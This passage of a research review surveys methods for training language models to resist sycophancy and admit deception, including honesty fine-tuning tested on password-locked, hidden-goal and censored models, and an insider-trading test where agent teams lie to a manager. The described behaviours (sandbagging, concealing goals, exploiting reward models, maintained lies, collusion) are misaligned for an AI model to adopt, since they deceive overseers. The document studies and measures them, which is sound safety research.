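After filtering, the target in every example from Wei and colleagues is an answer the model already gave when the user expressed no opinion. Consistency training applies the same idea without requiring the developer to know which answers are correct. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) describes recording the original model's response to a clean prompt, then using that response as the target for supervised fine-tuning on altered prompts, such as ones that include the user's opinion. A second version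 instead trains the model's internal activations on the altered prompt to match those on the clean one.

Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared training on responses with training on activations and found that both reduced sycophancy by similar amounts. Training on responses gave more protection against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Training on activations had almost no effect on how often the model refused harmless requests. Both methods use fresh data generated by the current model, so the targets don't go out of date as a fixed set of written answers can.

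Consistency training suits the definition of honesty used here because it teaches the model to say under pressure what it says without pressure. But it also preserves the model's mistakes. If the model names Thorin when nobody has expressed a view, it learns to keep naming Thorin when a user correctly suggests Gimli. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* also cites a 2026 study by Africa and Mani in which consistency training made existing misalignment worse. The developer therefore has to check whether the answer the model gives without pressure is the one worth keeping.

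### Changing only the parts involved in backing down

Wei and colleagues measured small losses from this training, but another study reports clearer damage. In *From Yes-Men to Truth-Tellers*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2024) found that ordinary supervised fine-tuning against sycophancy reduced general abilities, including arithmetic reasoning and writing code. They worked with Llama 2 chat and Mistral models, and tested for sycophancy by having the user reply to an answer by saying that it didn't seem right and asking if the model was sure. Llama 2 Chat 13B wrongly admitted a mistake on 99.92% of the questions and changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 81.11%.

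Chen and colleagues' alternative, pinpoint tuning, trains only a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. To choose the heads, they ran the model on a prompt in which the user doubts the answer and on a matching prompt in which the user accepts it. They then copied one head's output from the second run into the first and measured how much less likely the model became to begin its reply with an apology instead of saying it was sure. They repeated this for every head and ranked the heads by the size of the effect.

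About 4% of the heads had a noticeable effect. As the researchers disabled these heads, the share of replies with an apology fell from 100% to 18%. Training only the top-ranked heads reduced sycophancy at least as much as ordinary fine-tuning, and Chen and colleagues report little loss of general ability. They froze all the feed-forward layers because earlier research suggests these layers store most of a model's factual knowledge.

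### A comparison with 1,600 examples

Mytsyk and colleagues tested these methods on a small dataset. With ChatGPT's help, they wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions on subjects such as science, health and common myths, and paired each with a statement in which a user asserts the wrong answer. They used 800 questions for training, 100 for deciding when to stop training and 100 for the final test. They measured sycophancy as the share of questions on which the model's answer changed when they added the user's statement.

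To rerun the method of Wei and colleagues, they used LoRA to train SmolLM3-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters. The training set had 1,600 examples, made up of the 800 questions with and without the statement. They kept the model from the end of the second pass through these examples. They did not filter out questions the model couldn't answer, but such a filter would probably have removed few, because before this fine-tuning the model got 97 of the 100 test questions right when the user expressed no opinion.

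Sycophancy on the test questions fell from 0.24 to 0.01. Accuracy rose from 77% to 99% when the user made a wrong statement, and from 97% to 98% when the user did not. From these figures, we can infer that the untrained model changed 22 right answers to wrong ones and 2 wrong answers to right ones, while the trained model kept every right answer and corrected one wrong one. With only 100 questions, the trained model's true rate of changed answers could still be about 5%, and the researchers trained each model only once.

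They also developed a method that needs no correct answers, based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring rule from survey research. The model samples 64 responses to each question, each containing an answer and a prediction of what percentage of people would answer "true". Reinforcement learning then rewards answers that are more common among the 64 responses than predicted, and it also rewards accurate predictions. Suppose every prediction is that 25% will answer "false", and 40% of the responses actually do. The reward for the answer itself is then ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 for "false" and ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22 for "true". The idea is that an answer given only to please the user will be less common than predicted.

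The table compares this method with the others. The plain prompt asks only for an answer, and the second prompt also asks for the prediction. The two supervised methods (synthetic data and pinpoint tuning) used the plain prompt in training, and the two reinforcement learning methods used the second. Changes in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Method | Plain prompt: answers changed | Accuracy with / without the statement | Second prompt: answers changed | Accuracy with / without the statement |
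|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 1% | +22 / +1 | 2% | +22 / +6 |
| Pinpoint tuning | 3% | +19 / +2 | 19% | −12 / −15 |
| Truth Serum reward | 4% | +13 / −2 | 7% | +20 / 0 |
| Reward for correct answers | 5% | +17 / 0 | 2% | +22 / +2 |

Simple supervised training did at least as well as reinforcement learning here, and it used roughly one eightieth of the computation of the Truth Serum method. The Truth Serum method has the advantage of not needing reliable answers, so a developer who has 800 of them has little reason to choose it.

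Pinpoint tuning did well only with the prompt it was trained on. With the second prompt, accuracy fell by 15 points even when no user had expressed an opinion. Every response was still readable, so formatting doesn't explain the drop. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that pinpoint tuning protects a model's abilities, because Mytsyk and colleagues measured accuracy on their own questions, not on general benchmarks, and adapted the method to LoRA with a different learning rate. It is still a reason to test any such model with several wordings of the instructions.

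The fall to 0.01 comes from only one model, SmolLM3-3B, because Mytsyk and colleagues didn't train any others on the synthetic data. They tried the Truth Serum method on four other small models. On the true-or-false questions, it reduced sycophancy by 9 points for Phi-3 mini and made Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and Gemma 3 4B slightly worse. The comparison also doesn't include an untrained model with a better prompt. Mytsyk and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dubois and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, which found that rewriting the user's assertion as a neutral question works better than telling the model not to be sycophantic. An application could do this rewriting without training a model.

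*Mitigating Sycophancy in Decoder-Only Transformer Architectures* (Wang, 2024), an earlier rerun, reports that sycophancy in GPT-4o fell from 7% to 5% on 100 questions. It adds little evidence about fine-tuning because the experiment relied on prompt engineering.

### Longer conversations

Users who disagree often do so more than once. Mytsyk and colleagues also used conversations with five user turns, adapted from a benchmark called SYCON-Bench, and counted the turns before the model first gave in. They tested only the reinforcement learning method this way, after training the model on conversations of the same types. The results therefore don't show whether training on single questions transfers to conversations.

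In the debate conversations, a model passes each turn by repeating its first answer. In the false-premise conversations, it passes by choosing the correct option of two while the user keeps assuming something untrue. The table gives the average number of turns passed, out of five, before and after training.

| Model | Debate | False premise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 → 1.03 | 1.59 → 1.71 |
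| Phi-3 mini | 1.53 → 4.90 | 2.80 → 2.96 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.00 → 3.50 | 2.96 → 2.76 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.33 → 4.45 | 2.25 → 2.54 |

Three of the four models became much more consistent in debates, but none improved significantly on false premises. A model that never changed its answer would score 5 in the debates and about 2.5 on false premises, and the trained Phi-3 and Gemma models come close to those scores. The spread of Phi-3's scores on false premises also shows that it nearly always lasted all five turns or none, because it had learned to stick to its first answer, which was often wrong.

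These tests still make the model choose between fixed options, but much sycophancy occurs in open-ended conversation. Mytsyk and colleagues cite the ELEPHANT benchmark (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), in which models giving open-ended advice protected the user's self-image far more than people did. A model can tell someone that a poor decision was understandable without stating anything false, so training on true-or-false claims may not change this behaviour. Developers can check this by reading a sample of the model's ordinary advice from before and after training.

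### When resistance becomes stubbornness

A model that never gives in to incorrect objections may also reject correct ones. Most of the tests above can't detect this. In the false-sum test, the correct response is always to disagree, so a model that contradicted every user would get a perfect score. Wei and colleagues considered adding correct sums but left them out because the models couldn't reliably recognise them as correct, even without a user's opinion in the prompt.

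The problem is more serious in the rerun, because it affects the training data as well. Every user opinion that Mytsyk and colleagues wrote is wrong, so in half of their 1,600 examples the target is the opposite of what the user says. In the other half, the user gives no opinion. A model could fit these data by contradicting the user whenever they give an opinion and answering normally otherwise. It would then score close to 0 for sycophancy, as the trained model did. The experiment can't show whether the trained model learned this rule or learned to judge the question for itself. The original data from Wei and colleagues avoid this ambiguity, because their users are right half the time.

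A model can also have a low rate of changed answers because it gives the same answer to every question. Models started doing this in two of Mytsyk and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs. During the Phi-3 run, the sycophancy score reached zero while accuracy fell to 49%, and the researchers had to choose an earlier version of the model by hand.

Even balanced data teach a model that the user's opinion contains no information, because in those data the opinion is random and the model is right to ignore it. Real users are often right, and whether the model should change its answer depends on how confident it was before they disagreed. Suppose a model is choosing between Gimli and Thorin, and users say "Thorin" three times as often when it is correct as when it isn't. A model that is 95% sure of Gimli should still be about 86% sure after the user says Thorin, and should keep its answer.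 A model that starts at 60% should fall to about 33% and switch. Switching is honest when the model has become less sure of its original answer, and sycophantic otherwise.

A test for overcorrection therefore needs both kinds of disagreement:

1. Ask the model a set of questions without any opinion, and separate those it gets right from those it gets wrong.
2. Where it was right, have the user propose a plausible wrong answer. Where it was wrong, have the user propose the correct one.
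3. Write two versions of each objection, one that only asserts the answer and one that gives a reason. The reasons for wrong answers should sound as convincing as the others, or the model can simply give in to anyone who offers a reason.
4. Separately, show the model each reason in a neutral prompt and ask the question again. This shows whether the reason changes the model's answer when no user is pressing for it.

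Suppose a developer runs this test on 100 questions of each kind. Before training, the model gives in to 40 of the wrong objections and 80 of the justified ones. The table compares it with two possible results of training:

| Model | Gives in to wrong objections | Gives in to justified objections | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 140 of 200 |
| Stubborn | 5 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 105 of 200 |
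| Discerning | 5 of 100 | 75 of 100 | 170 of 200 |

A test with only wrong objections would show sycophancy falling from 40% to 5% for both trained models. But the stubborn model gives fewer correct final answers than the untrained one. At these rates, it would do better only if more than two thirds of users' objections were wrong. Developers who know how often their users are right can weight the two columns to match.

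According to Mytsyk and colleagues, SycEval (Fanous and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "regressive" sycophancy, where giving in leads to a wrong answer, from "progressive" sycophancy, where it leads to a right one. Reporting both rates before and after training would show whether training had made the model stubborn. But counting every switch to a correct answer as sycophancy would penalise a model that had good reason to switch. The neutral prompt in step 4 matters for this reason.

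A developer could write three training versions of each question, in which the user is right, wrong or silent, with the same correct answer as the target. With 500 questions, that makes 1,500 examples that a model can't fit by always agreeing with the user or always disagreeing. The developer could then add conversations in which the model's first answer is wrong, the user gives a reason the model can check, and the model accepts the correction. In those conversations, the loss should cover only the model's final reply, because training on its first answer would teach it the mistake.

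## Training against deliberate falsehood with general honesty examples

A developer needs to know the correct answer to write the sycophancy examples, but often can't know it when a model deliberately says something false. The developer can look up whether Thorin appears in *The Lord of the Rings*, but not what goal a model acquired in training or whether it held back on a hard problem. The only source for those answers is the model, which may not be honest. The training examples therefore have to come from unrelated situations where the honest answer is obvious, and the developer has to hope that the honesty transfers.

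Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested this approach at Anthropic. They excluded any training data that required knowledge of the test situations to produce. They defined lying broadly, as stating something the model believes is false, even without intending to mislead. By this definition, a model lies if it names Toronto as the capital of France when a user asks for a wrong answer. Ren and colleagues probably wouldn't count this as a lie, because their definition requires an attempt to make someone accept the statement as true.

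### How to produce honest replies without labels

Wang and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 3.7 to write about 10,000 system prompts that encourage deception. One describes a car mechanic who should play down serious safety faults. They then built two kinds of example from these prompts.

In the "Goals" examples, the user asks whether the model has any deceptive goals or instructions that could cause harm. In the target reply, the model admits that it does and describes them. In the "Follow-up" examples, the model has already misled the user, for instance by calling a grinding brake normal. The user asks whether the advice was honest, and in the target reply the model admits that it wasn't. These resemble the self-report data in *Spilling the Beans* (2025). The main training set contained equal amounts of each kind.

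Sonnet 3.7 also wrote the honest replies. The researchers added an instruction h to the prompt x, telling the model to be honest and not to mention the instruction. They sampled a reply y from p(y | h, x), removed h, and trained on the loss −log p(y | x). This teaches the model to give the same kind of honest reply without the instruction.

The deceptive instruction is in the prompt, so the model can see that its confession is true. These examples therefore avoid the main danger of off-target honesty data, which is teaching a model to assert things it has no grounds for. But they are also easy, because the model only has to report text in the prompt, while in the cases that matter most, the concealed information is in its weights.

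Another weakness is that every example ends in a confession, so a model could fit the data by confessing whenever someone questions its honesty, much as it could fit the 1,600 sycophancy examples by contradicting every user. A developer can fix this by adding examples with harmless system prompts and truthful earlier answers, in which the target response says there is nothing to confess.

### Five kinds of dishonesty

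Wang and colleagues chose test situations that differ in what the model conceals and why. In the first two below, they tested the public version of Claude Sonnet 3.7. In the other three, they used models that researchers had trained to lie or conceal knowledge.

| Setting | Model | Dishonest behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Sonnet 3.7 | Misstates a fact because its role gives it a reason to |
| Harm Pressure | Sonnet 3.7 | Chooses a wrong answer when the user implies a harmful purpose |
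| Password Lock | Altered Sonnet 3.7 | Solves mathematics problems badly unless the prompt contains a password |
| Secret Side Constraint | Altered Sonnet 3.7 | Follows an instruction written in a simple cipher, then denies knowing of it |
| Hidden goal | Altered Haiku 3.5 | Pursues a goal it learned in training and denies having it |

The hidden goal is to exploit flaws in reward models. Researchers had trained the model on documents describing 52 invented flaws, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

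For MASK, the cipher and the hidden goal, another Claude model judged the replies, using information such as the decoded instruction. For the other two settings, the researchers measured accuracy on questions that the original model got right at least 75% of the time when it had no reason to hide the answer. They counted a model as honest on a question if its accuracy under pressure was no more than 20 percentage points below the original model's accuracy without pressure. For example, if the original model answered a neutral version correctly 90% of the time, the trained model had to reach 70% on the harmful version.

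The password-locked model gives poor solutions by default, so it may not recognise that they are wrong, in which case it isn't lying. As evidence that it does recognise this, the researchers had it continue the conversation, and it described wrong solutions as wrong 77% of the time. However, it also described correct solutions as wrong 40% of the time, so the results in this setting are less certain evidence about honesty than the others.

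### From 27% to 65%

Across the five settings, honesty fine-tuning raised the average honesty rate from 27% to 52%. Adding an honesty prompt at test time raised it to 65%. That prompt states that the model has an "honest-only" mode and marks the user's question as belonging to that mode. The prompt repeats a sentence from the instruction used to generate the training replies, but the fine-tuning data did not include that sentence.

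Results varied widely around the average. The best combination of training and prompting scored around 80% or higher on MASK, Harm Pressure and the cipher. On Password Lock, it recovered 58% of the unlocked model's performance. Results were weakest in the hidden-goal setting, where the honesty rate was 36% after fine-tuning and 10% with prompting.

The high score on MASK is the weakest evidence of transfer, because both MASK and the Goals examples use system prompts to encourage deception, a similarity Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that the Goals examples alone produced more honesty than the equal mixture. The cipher result is better evidence, since the model had to reveal an instruction in a form that did not appear in the honesty data.

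The low score on the hidden goal has several possible explanations, which the experiment doesn't separate. Wang and colleagues aren't sure how much the model knows about its own goal, so the highest possible score could be well below 100%. This is also the only setting based on Haiku 3.5. The training replies came from Sonnet 3.7, so they are off-policy for this model but close to on-policy for the other four.

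Even a low rate of honest answers could help someone investigating a model. When given the honesty prompt, the fine-tuned model sometimes disclosed specific habits, such as recommending chocolate in recipes where it was inappropriate. An investigator could check these claims by asking for recipes. But an investigator who can check answers could avoid the work of fine-tuning by giving the original model an honesty prompt and asking four times. In every setting except the cipher, this was more likely to produce at least one honest answer than asking the fine-tuned model once.

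Repeating a question helps because each answer is another chance to get an honest one. As a rough estimate, if each answer has an independent 10% chance of being honest, at least one of four will be honest 34% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴), about the same as the fine-tuned model's 36%. This doesn't help an ordinary user, who sees one answer and can't tell whether it is honest.

Prompting also slightly improves the results of the same kind of training in another model. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on Anthropic's data, which are off-policy for that model. An honesty prompt raised the best average AUROC from 0.864 to 0.884. Because AUROC measures ranking, this gain can't be compared with the honesty rates above.

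Wang and colleagues report no test of general capability before and after training. They say the training might make a model lose abilities or refuse to take part in harmless fiction, but point out that developers could still use a damaged but honest model to inspect the original. That is reasonable for an auditing tool, but a developer who wants to release the model has to measure these side effects, because the results don't show how large they are.

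### What the control fine-tunes rule out

Three of the five models had been trained to lie or conceal, and further training on anything could make them forget what they had learned. On Harm Pressure, almost any change to the model could also raise the honesty rate, which starts at 0% because the researchers kept only questions on which Sonnet 3.7 had answered the harmful version wrongly.

To check for this, Wang and colleagues trained the same models on other data, including code, ordinary instructions and web text. Honesty fine-tuning clearly had a larger effect than any of these controls, which is good evidence that the content of the honesty data mattered, at least for these Claude models.

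But the controls differ from the honesty data in both their prompts and their replies, so the honesty-trained models may have just learned to ignore suspicious system prompts. A closer control would keep the same deceptive system prompts but ask questions they don't affect, such as how to reset a car's clock, and train on normal answers. If that control also raised honesty, the confessions would account for less of the improvement.

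### Models trained to censor

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested the approach on two Qwen3 models from China, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters. Their developer had trained them to censor political subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs, and researchers had not altered them to make them lie. The models often refuse to answer questions on these subjects or make false claims, but they occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they have the knowledge.

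The researchers generated 960 questions on 12 subjects and kept the 100 that the larger model answered least accurately. They used ten to choose their methods and the other 90 for the final test. Each model answered every question ten times, and Gemini 3 Flash scored the answers from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. The researchers call this an honesty score, although as this report uses the terms, it is closer to a measure of accuracy. A higher score can still indicate greater honesty, because the training data was unrelated to the censored subjects and so couldn't have taught the models the missing facts.

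The researchers trained LoRA adapters on up to 5,000 examples from each of several datasets, including Anthropic's, which contained 10,000 Goals examples and 9,930 Follow-up examples. (An earlier version of the Goals data contained dishonest replies, so it matters which version a developer has.) Anthropic's data did not score best on the ten development questions, and they chose a set adapted from work by Dietz and colleagues, in which Qwen3-32B had written the replies. Some of its system prompts are harmless and others deceptive. After the model's first answer, the user asks whether it was fully honest, and the target reply gives a truthful assessment. Because some first answers are honest and others are not, a model can't fit these examples by always confessing.

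The table compares this training with methods that change only the prompt. For the "system prompt" row, the researchers chose the best instruction for each model. They told the larger model to be completely honest and the smaller one to act as a neutral encyclopedia. In the last row, the question appears in a document in which an unbiased AI corrects a censored one.

| Method | 32B: score | 32B: answers with a false claim | 8B: score | 8B: answers with a false claim |
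|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| System prompt | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| 16 truthful answers in the prompt | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| Document with an unbiased AI | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |

For the larger model, a short instruction to be honest worked as well as training, and both of the longer prompts worked much better. Training was much more useful for the smaller model. It more than doubled the model's score and cut refusals from 17.6% to 0.9%, while the system prompt doubled refusals to 35.4%. The share of answers with a false claim fell much less, from 45.4% to 37.0%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from the model including facts it had previously left out, since the average answer mentioned 14.1% of the expected facts before training and 52.3% after. No method stopped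 either model from making false claims. GPT-4.1 mini, the uncensored model that supplied the reference facts, scored 94.0.

### Why ordinary instruction data also raised honesty

As a control, Casademunt and colleagues trained the Qwen models on the Alpaca instruction data, which contain no examples specifically about honesty. This also produced high honesty scores on the ten development questions. They then trained again on the same Alpaca questions with new answers from DeepSeek-V3.2, another Chinese model. The appendix describes the result as close to the baseline, while the main text calls it a decrease. With only ten questions, the difference between those descriptions is small.

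If ordinary instructions can make a censored model more truthful, as the first result suggests, then a higher score after honesty training doesn't show that the honest examples caused the improvement. Part of the gain could come from disrupting the censorship, which the developer had added late in training.

The second result makes that explanation less likely. The DeepSeek version used the same questions and still didn't help, so further training is not enough by itself and the answers must matter. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that the original Alpaca answers may lead the model to adopt non-Chinese values. If so, honesty examples written by Claude could have the same effect, and a developer might mistake a change in political outlook for a change in honesty.

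However, replies written by the Qwen models generally worked better than those written by Claude, and the final training set came from Qwen3-32B, so a Western source can't explain those gains. The researchers also report that honesty data did better than ordinary chat data overall. The honesty content probably contributes, but nobody has measured how much, because the comparison with Alpaca covers only the ten development questions.

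To measure how much of the gain is due to honesty, a developer could train control models on data from the same source as the honesty data, but with replies that Qwen wrote under an added instruction to be formal instead of honest. The developer would then test both kinds of model on the full 90 questions.

Putting answers to random chat requests in the prompt, instead of the 16 truthful answers, also raised the honesty score noticeably. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having earlier conversation in the context, which may make the model less likely to refuse.

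The honesty training also made Qwen3-32B more likely to confess wrongly. The researchers showed the fine-tuned models answers from the untrained versions, as if they were the models' own, and asked whether anything in them was false or biased. Qwen3-32B wrongly confessed to 27.0% of truthful answers before training and 55.1% afterwards, and it caught no more of the untruthful ones (77.3%, compared with 77.6% before). The smaller model improved on this test, catching 76.1% of untruthful answers instead of 20.5%, while still wrongly confessing to about half of the truthful ones. A developer should therefore test a model on truthful answers as well as untruthful ones, because a model that confesses regardless of the truth will look honest if tested only on untruthful answers.

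### Does the model lie less or do less that it would lie about?

Anthropic's examples have also been useful in a situation very different from confessing to a system prompt. In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used them to train seven open models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, then tested the models in a simulated investment firm. The model receives a tip about a merger that isn't public, decides whether to trade, reports its reasons to a manager, and answers when the manager asks directly whether it knew about the merger. In some runs, three copies of the model divide the work as a team. None of the honesty examples involve insider trading.

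The table gives the percentage of all runs in which the model made the illegal trade, and the percentage in which it also lied about the trade and kept lying when questioned.

| | Illegal trades before | Illegal trades after | Maintained lies before | Maintained lies after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 35% | 24% | 31% | 16% |
| Team of three | 68% | 37% | 62% | 30% |

Maintained lies fell by about half, but much of that drop, especially for teams, came from the models making fewer illegal trades, which left them less to lie about. The share of illegal trades that ended in a maintained lie (the last two columns divided by the first two) fell less, from 89% to 67% for single models and from 91% to 81% for teams. The training therefore improved more than the models' truthfulness. The main comparison also lacks a control fine-tune, so ordinary instruction data might have produced some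 of the same change.

Onyame and colleagues then added a second stage, which trains each model on its own replies to new honesty prompts. An honesty-trained model from the same family, usually a smaller one, computes its own probabilities for each next token in those replies, and training moves the first model's probabilities towards them. Maintained lies fell further, to 6% for single models and 15% for teams.

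The researchers tested general ability only after both stages of training, using school mathematics, science questions and MMLU. Accuracy changed by no more than a point in 11 of the 21 comparisons. The largest loss was 3.19 points, for Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics, which would exceed a two-point limit. The researchers don't give scores after the first stage alone, so it's unclear whether the honesty examples or the later training caused this loss.

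### Self-other overlap: training without honest replies

All of these methods need examples of honest speech. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) instead change how a model represents other people. They reason that deceiving someone requires a model to treat that person's situation differently from its own, so reducing that difference should make deception harder.

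Their training data are pairs of prompts that differ only in who they are about. In one, the model plans to steal an item and would have to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans to steal the item and the model would have to suggest a room to Bob. The model processes both prompts, and the loss is the mean squared difference between its activations at one chosen layer:

L = mean of (A_self − A_other)²

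Training a LoRA adapter reduces this difference. The loss contains no target reply, so the developer never specifies what an honest answer would be.

The main test uses a closely related story. The model and a burglar called Bob both want to steal an expensive object, and Bob asks which room it is in. Naming the room with the cheap object counts as deception. The researchers trained each model five times with different random seeds and tested each trained version on 250 variants of the story, with objects and rooms that did not appear in training. The "treasure hunt" and "escape room" stories test whether the effects of training transfer to different situations. The table shows the rate of deceptive answers before and after training.

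| Model | Burglar story | Escape room | Treasure hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% → 17.3% | 98.8% → 59.2% | 100% → 99.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% → 9.4% | 98.8% → 6.6% | 100% → 0% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% → 2.7% | 100% → 0.5% | 99.6% → 0% |

Asking the models to be honest to Bob had almost no effect, so training did something that a short prompt could not. The two larger models also became honest in the new stories, while Mistral 7B deceived as often as before in the treasure hunt. Repeating the training with five seeds makes these results more reliable than most in this area. Gemma's results varied widely between seeds, averaging 9.4% with a standard deviation of 7.1 points.

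The effect on general ability was small. On MT-Bench, which scores open-ended replies out of ten, Mistral went from 7.26 to 7.30, Gemma from 8.81 to 8.40 and CalmeRys from 8.96 to 8.50. The two models that transferred well lost 0.4 to 0.5 points, and the one that transferred poorly lost nothing. Three models are too few to show that successful transfer comes with this loss, but developers should allow for the possibility.

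Blurring the distinction between self and others could also damage abilities that depend on it. To test this, Carauleanu and colleagues asked each model where Bob would think an object was when he and the model had seen it in different places. Mistral and Gemma still answered every question correctly, but CalmeRys's accuracy fell from 100% to 95.2%.

It isn't clear that the method works for the reason its designers give. In Gemma, the designers found no change in the difference between self and other representations when they measured it across one type of layer, but they found a reduction when they then measured it across the attention layers. They chose the second measure after seeing the first result, so the reduction is weaker support for their theory, though this doesn't affect the fall in deceptive answers.

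A simpler explanation is that the models learned to name the room with the expensive object whenever someone asks for a recommendation. That answer would count as honest in the burglar story, where Bob always wants the expensive object. Adding stories in which Bob wants the cheap object would test this explanation, because a model that always names the expensive object's room would then send him to the wrong one.

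## Training a model to admit false answers, and the accuracy this can cost

Anthropic's Follow-up examples begin with a misleading reply but train the model only on the confession that follows. They resemble an earlier method, self-report fine-tuning, which also trains the model to give the false answer. Chloe Li, Mary Phuong and Daniel Tan introduced that method in *Spilling the Beans*, where training on 770 short examples about school-level facts led a model to disclose objectives it had been instructed to keep secret. The same training made the model answer about four in ten easy questions wrongly.

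### From factual mistakes to hidden objectives

GPT-4.1 wrote 385 questions on 12 subjects, each with a correct and an incorrect answer, and Claude Sonnet 4 checked the correct answers. Each question appears in two training examples. In one, the model answers correctly, the user asks whether the answer was true, and the model says yes. In the other, the model answers incorrectly and says no when asked. Because the right reply is yes in half the examples, a model can't fit the data by confessing every time, as it could with Anthropic's examples.

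The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the examples for three epochs (complete passes through the data), using one random seed. They tested it on four much longer tasks, such as booking travel or tutoring a student. In half of the runs, the system prompt included a second objective that the user wouldn't want and an instruction to keep it confidential. After each run, the researchers asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

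Before training, GPT-4.1 never admitted to a hidden objective when asked directly, so its F1 score for detection was 0. After training, its score was 0.98. A model that always confessed would have scored 0.67. The trained model falsely confessed in at most 1% of the trials without a hidden objective. It also disclosed between 28% and 100% of the details of its objective, depending on the task, while the untrained model disclosed none.

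Scores varied with the wording of the question. Two questions about honesty and transparency each gave an average F1 of 0.84, but two about harm gave only 0.32 and 0.55. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the objectives themselves, since booking needlessly expensive flights is undesirable but not obviously harmful.

The training changed what the model said about its behaviour, but the researchers found no significant difference in how often it carried out the hidden objective. As in Anthropic's Goals examples, the objective was written in the prompt. *Spilling the Beans* warns that the results may not hold for an objective that a model has learned in training and can't put into words.

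### Where the lost accuracy comes from

When an example contains two replies by the model, the developer can choose which of them to train on. Let x be the question, y₁ the first answer, u the user's follow-up question and y₂ the admission. Training on both replies minimises

−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁, u)

The second term teaches the model to report honestly on whatever it has just said. But y₁ is false in half of the examples, and the first term makes those false answers more likely. The researchers included it on purpose, so that the model would learn to admit its own mistakes.

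They also trained two versions on only one of the replies. The table gives each version's accuracy on 400 new questions of the same kind, how often it correctly classified a given answer as true or false, and how often it followed the system prompt over a conflicting user request.

| Trained on | First answers correct | Admissions correct | System prompt obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (GPT-4.1) | 99% | 98% | 72% |
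| Both replies | 61% | 96% | 61% |
| First answer only | 66% | 73% | 29% |
| Admission only | 95% | 96% | 78% |

Training on both replies lowered accuracy by 38 points, compared with 4 points for training on the admission alone. The model trained on both replies gave false answers to 39% of the questions, approaching the 50% in its training data.

Standard capability tests missed this damage. The researchers found no significant difference on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) or Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions). This is weak evidence that the model's abilities were intact, since AIME has only 30 problems a year and three answers change the score by 10 points. All three tests also use hard questions, while the damage was to easy ones. The trained model tended to give short answers without written reasoning, like those in its training data, and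 this lowered its scores until the researchers asked it to reason step by step. A developer who uses this method should also test the model on simple questions that it answered correctly before training.

Training only on the admission, an obvious remedy, removed most of the benefit. Detection fell sharply on two of the four tasks, and the model disclosed no details on any of them. Some of the benefit returned when the researchers gave the examples with false answers a system prompt instructing the model to answer falsely.

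Their explanation is that learning to give false answers also makes a model worse at admitting them. The version trained only on first answers supports this, since its admissions were correct 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on admissions then has more to correct, so it changes the model more, with wider effects.

### More honest or less obedient?

Training on both replies may have increased disclosure by making the model less obedient rather than more honest. In all four tasks, a model that honestly reports its objective disobeys its system prompt. In a test of 247 conflicts unrelated to lying, training on both replies reduced obedience from 72% to 61%. Training on the admission alone raised it to 78%, and that version disclosed much less. The researchers think the loss of obedience probably contributed to the increase in disclosure but was unlikely to be the main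 cause.

Another of their experiments gives some support for that view. They collected very difficult questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong in all ten attempts, giving the same wrong answer at least 70% of the time. They treated this answer as the model's belief and built two datasets with the same first answers but different admissions. In the first, the admissions matched the facts, so the model learned to call its usual answer false. In the second, they matched the model's belief, so it learned to call that answer true. The first dataset produced almost no transfer to the hidden-objective tasks, while the second restored much of it. Because the first answers were the same, any disobedience that comes from learning false answers should have been similar in the two models.

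This is also some of the best evidence that an honesty example has to match what the model believes, even where the model is wrong. A developer who corrects the admissions against an answer key may remove the intended effect. Careless labels also do harm, since reversing 10% of the admissions at random was enough to reduce transfer.

Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary instruction data did not weaken the effect, and the model disclosed more details than before. Adding a system prompt to every training example had mixed results. A prompt describing an assistant that values honesty above all else increased disclosure on two tasks. A prompt telling the model to admit factual mistakes eliminated disclosure on two tasks, presumably because the model could treat each admission as following an instruction. Anthropic's researchers avoided this problem by deleting the honesty instruction before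 training.

### Supplied errors and the model's own errors

If the model loses accuracy because the training teaches it new mistakes, a developer could try using mistakes it already makes. Chaurasia, Tan and Li tested this in a 2026 follow-up, also with GPT-4.1. They asked the model each question in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ten times and kept the questions it answered correctly in 40% to 80% of attempts. They built two versions of the self-report data from these questions. The "supplied" version used wrong options that the model had never chosen, and the "own" version used wrong answers from its ten attempts. The questions, format and training settings were the same for both.

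Each version had 1,188 multiple-choice examples (594 questions) and 976 free-form examples (488 questions). The two studies use different terms for the same recipe. *Spilling the Beans* calls its false answers on-policy because the model learns to produce them, while the follow-up calls the recipe off-policy because the answers came from outside the model. This section uses the follow-up's definition.

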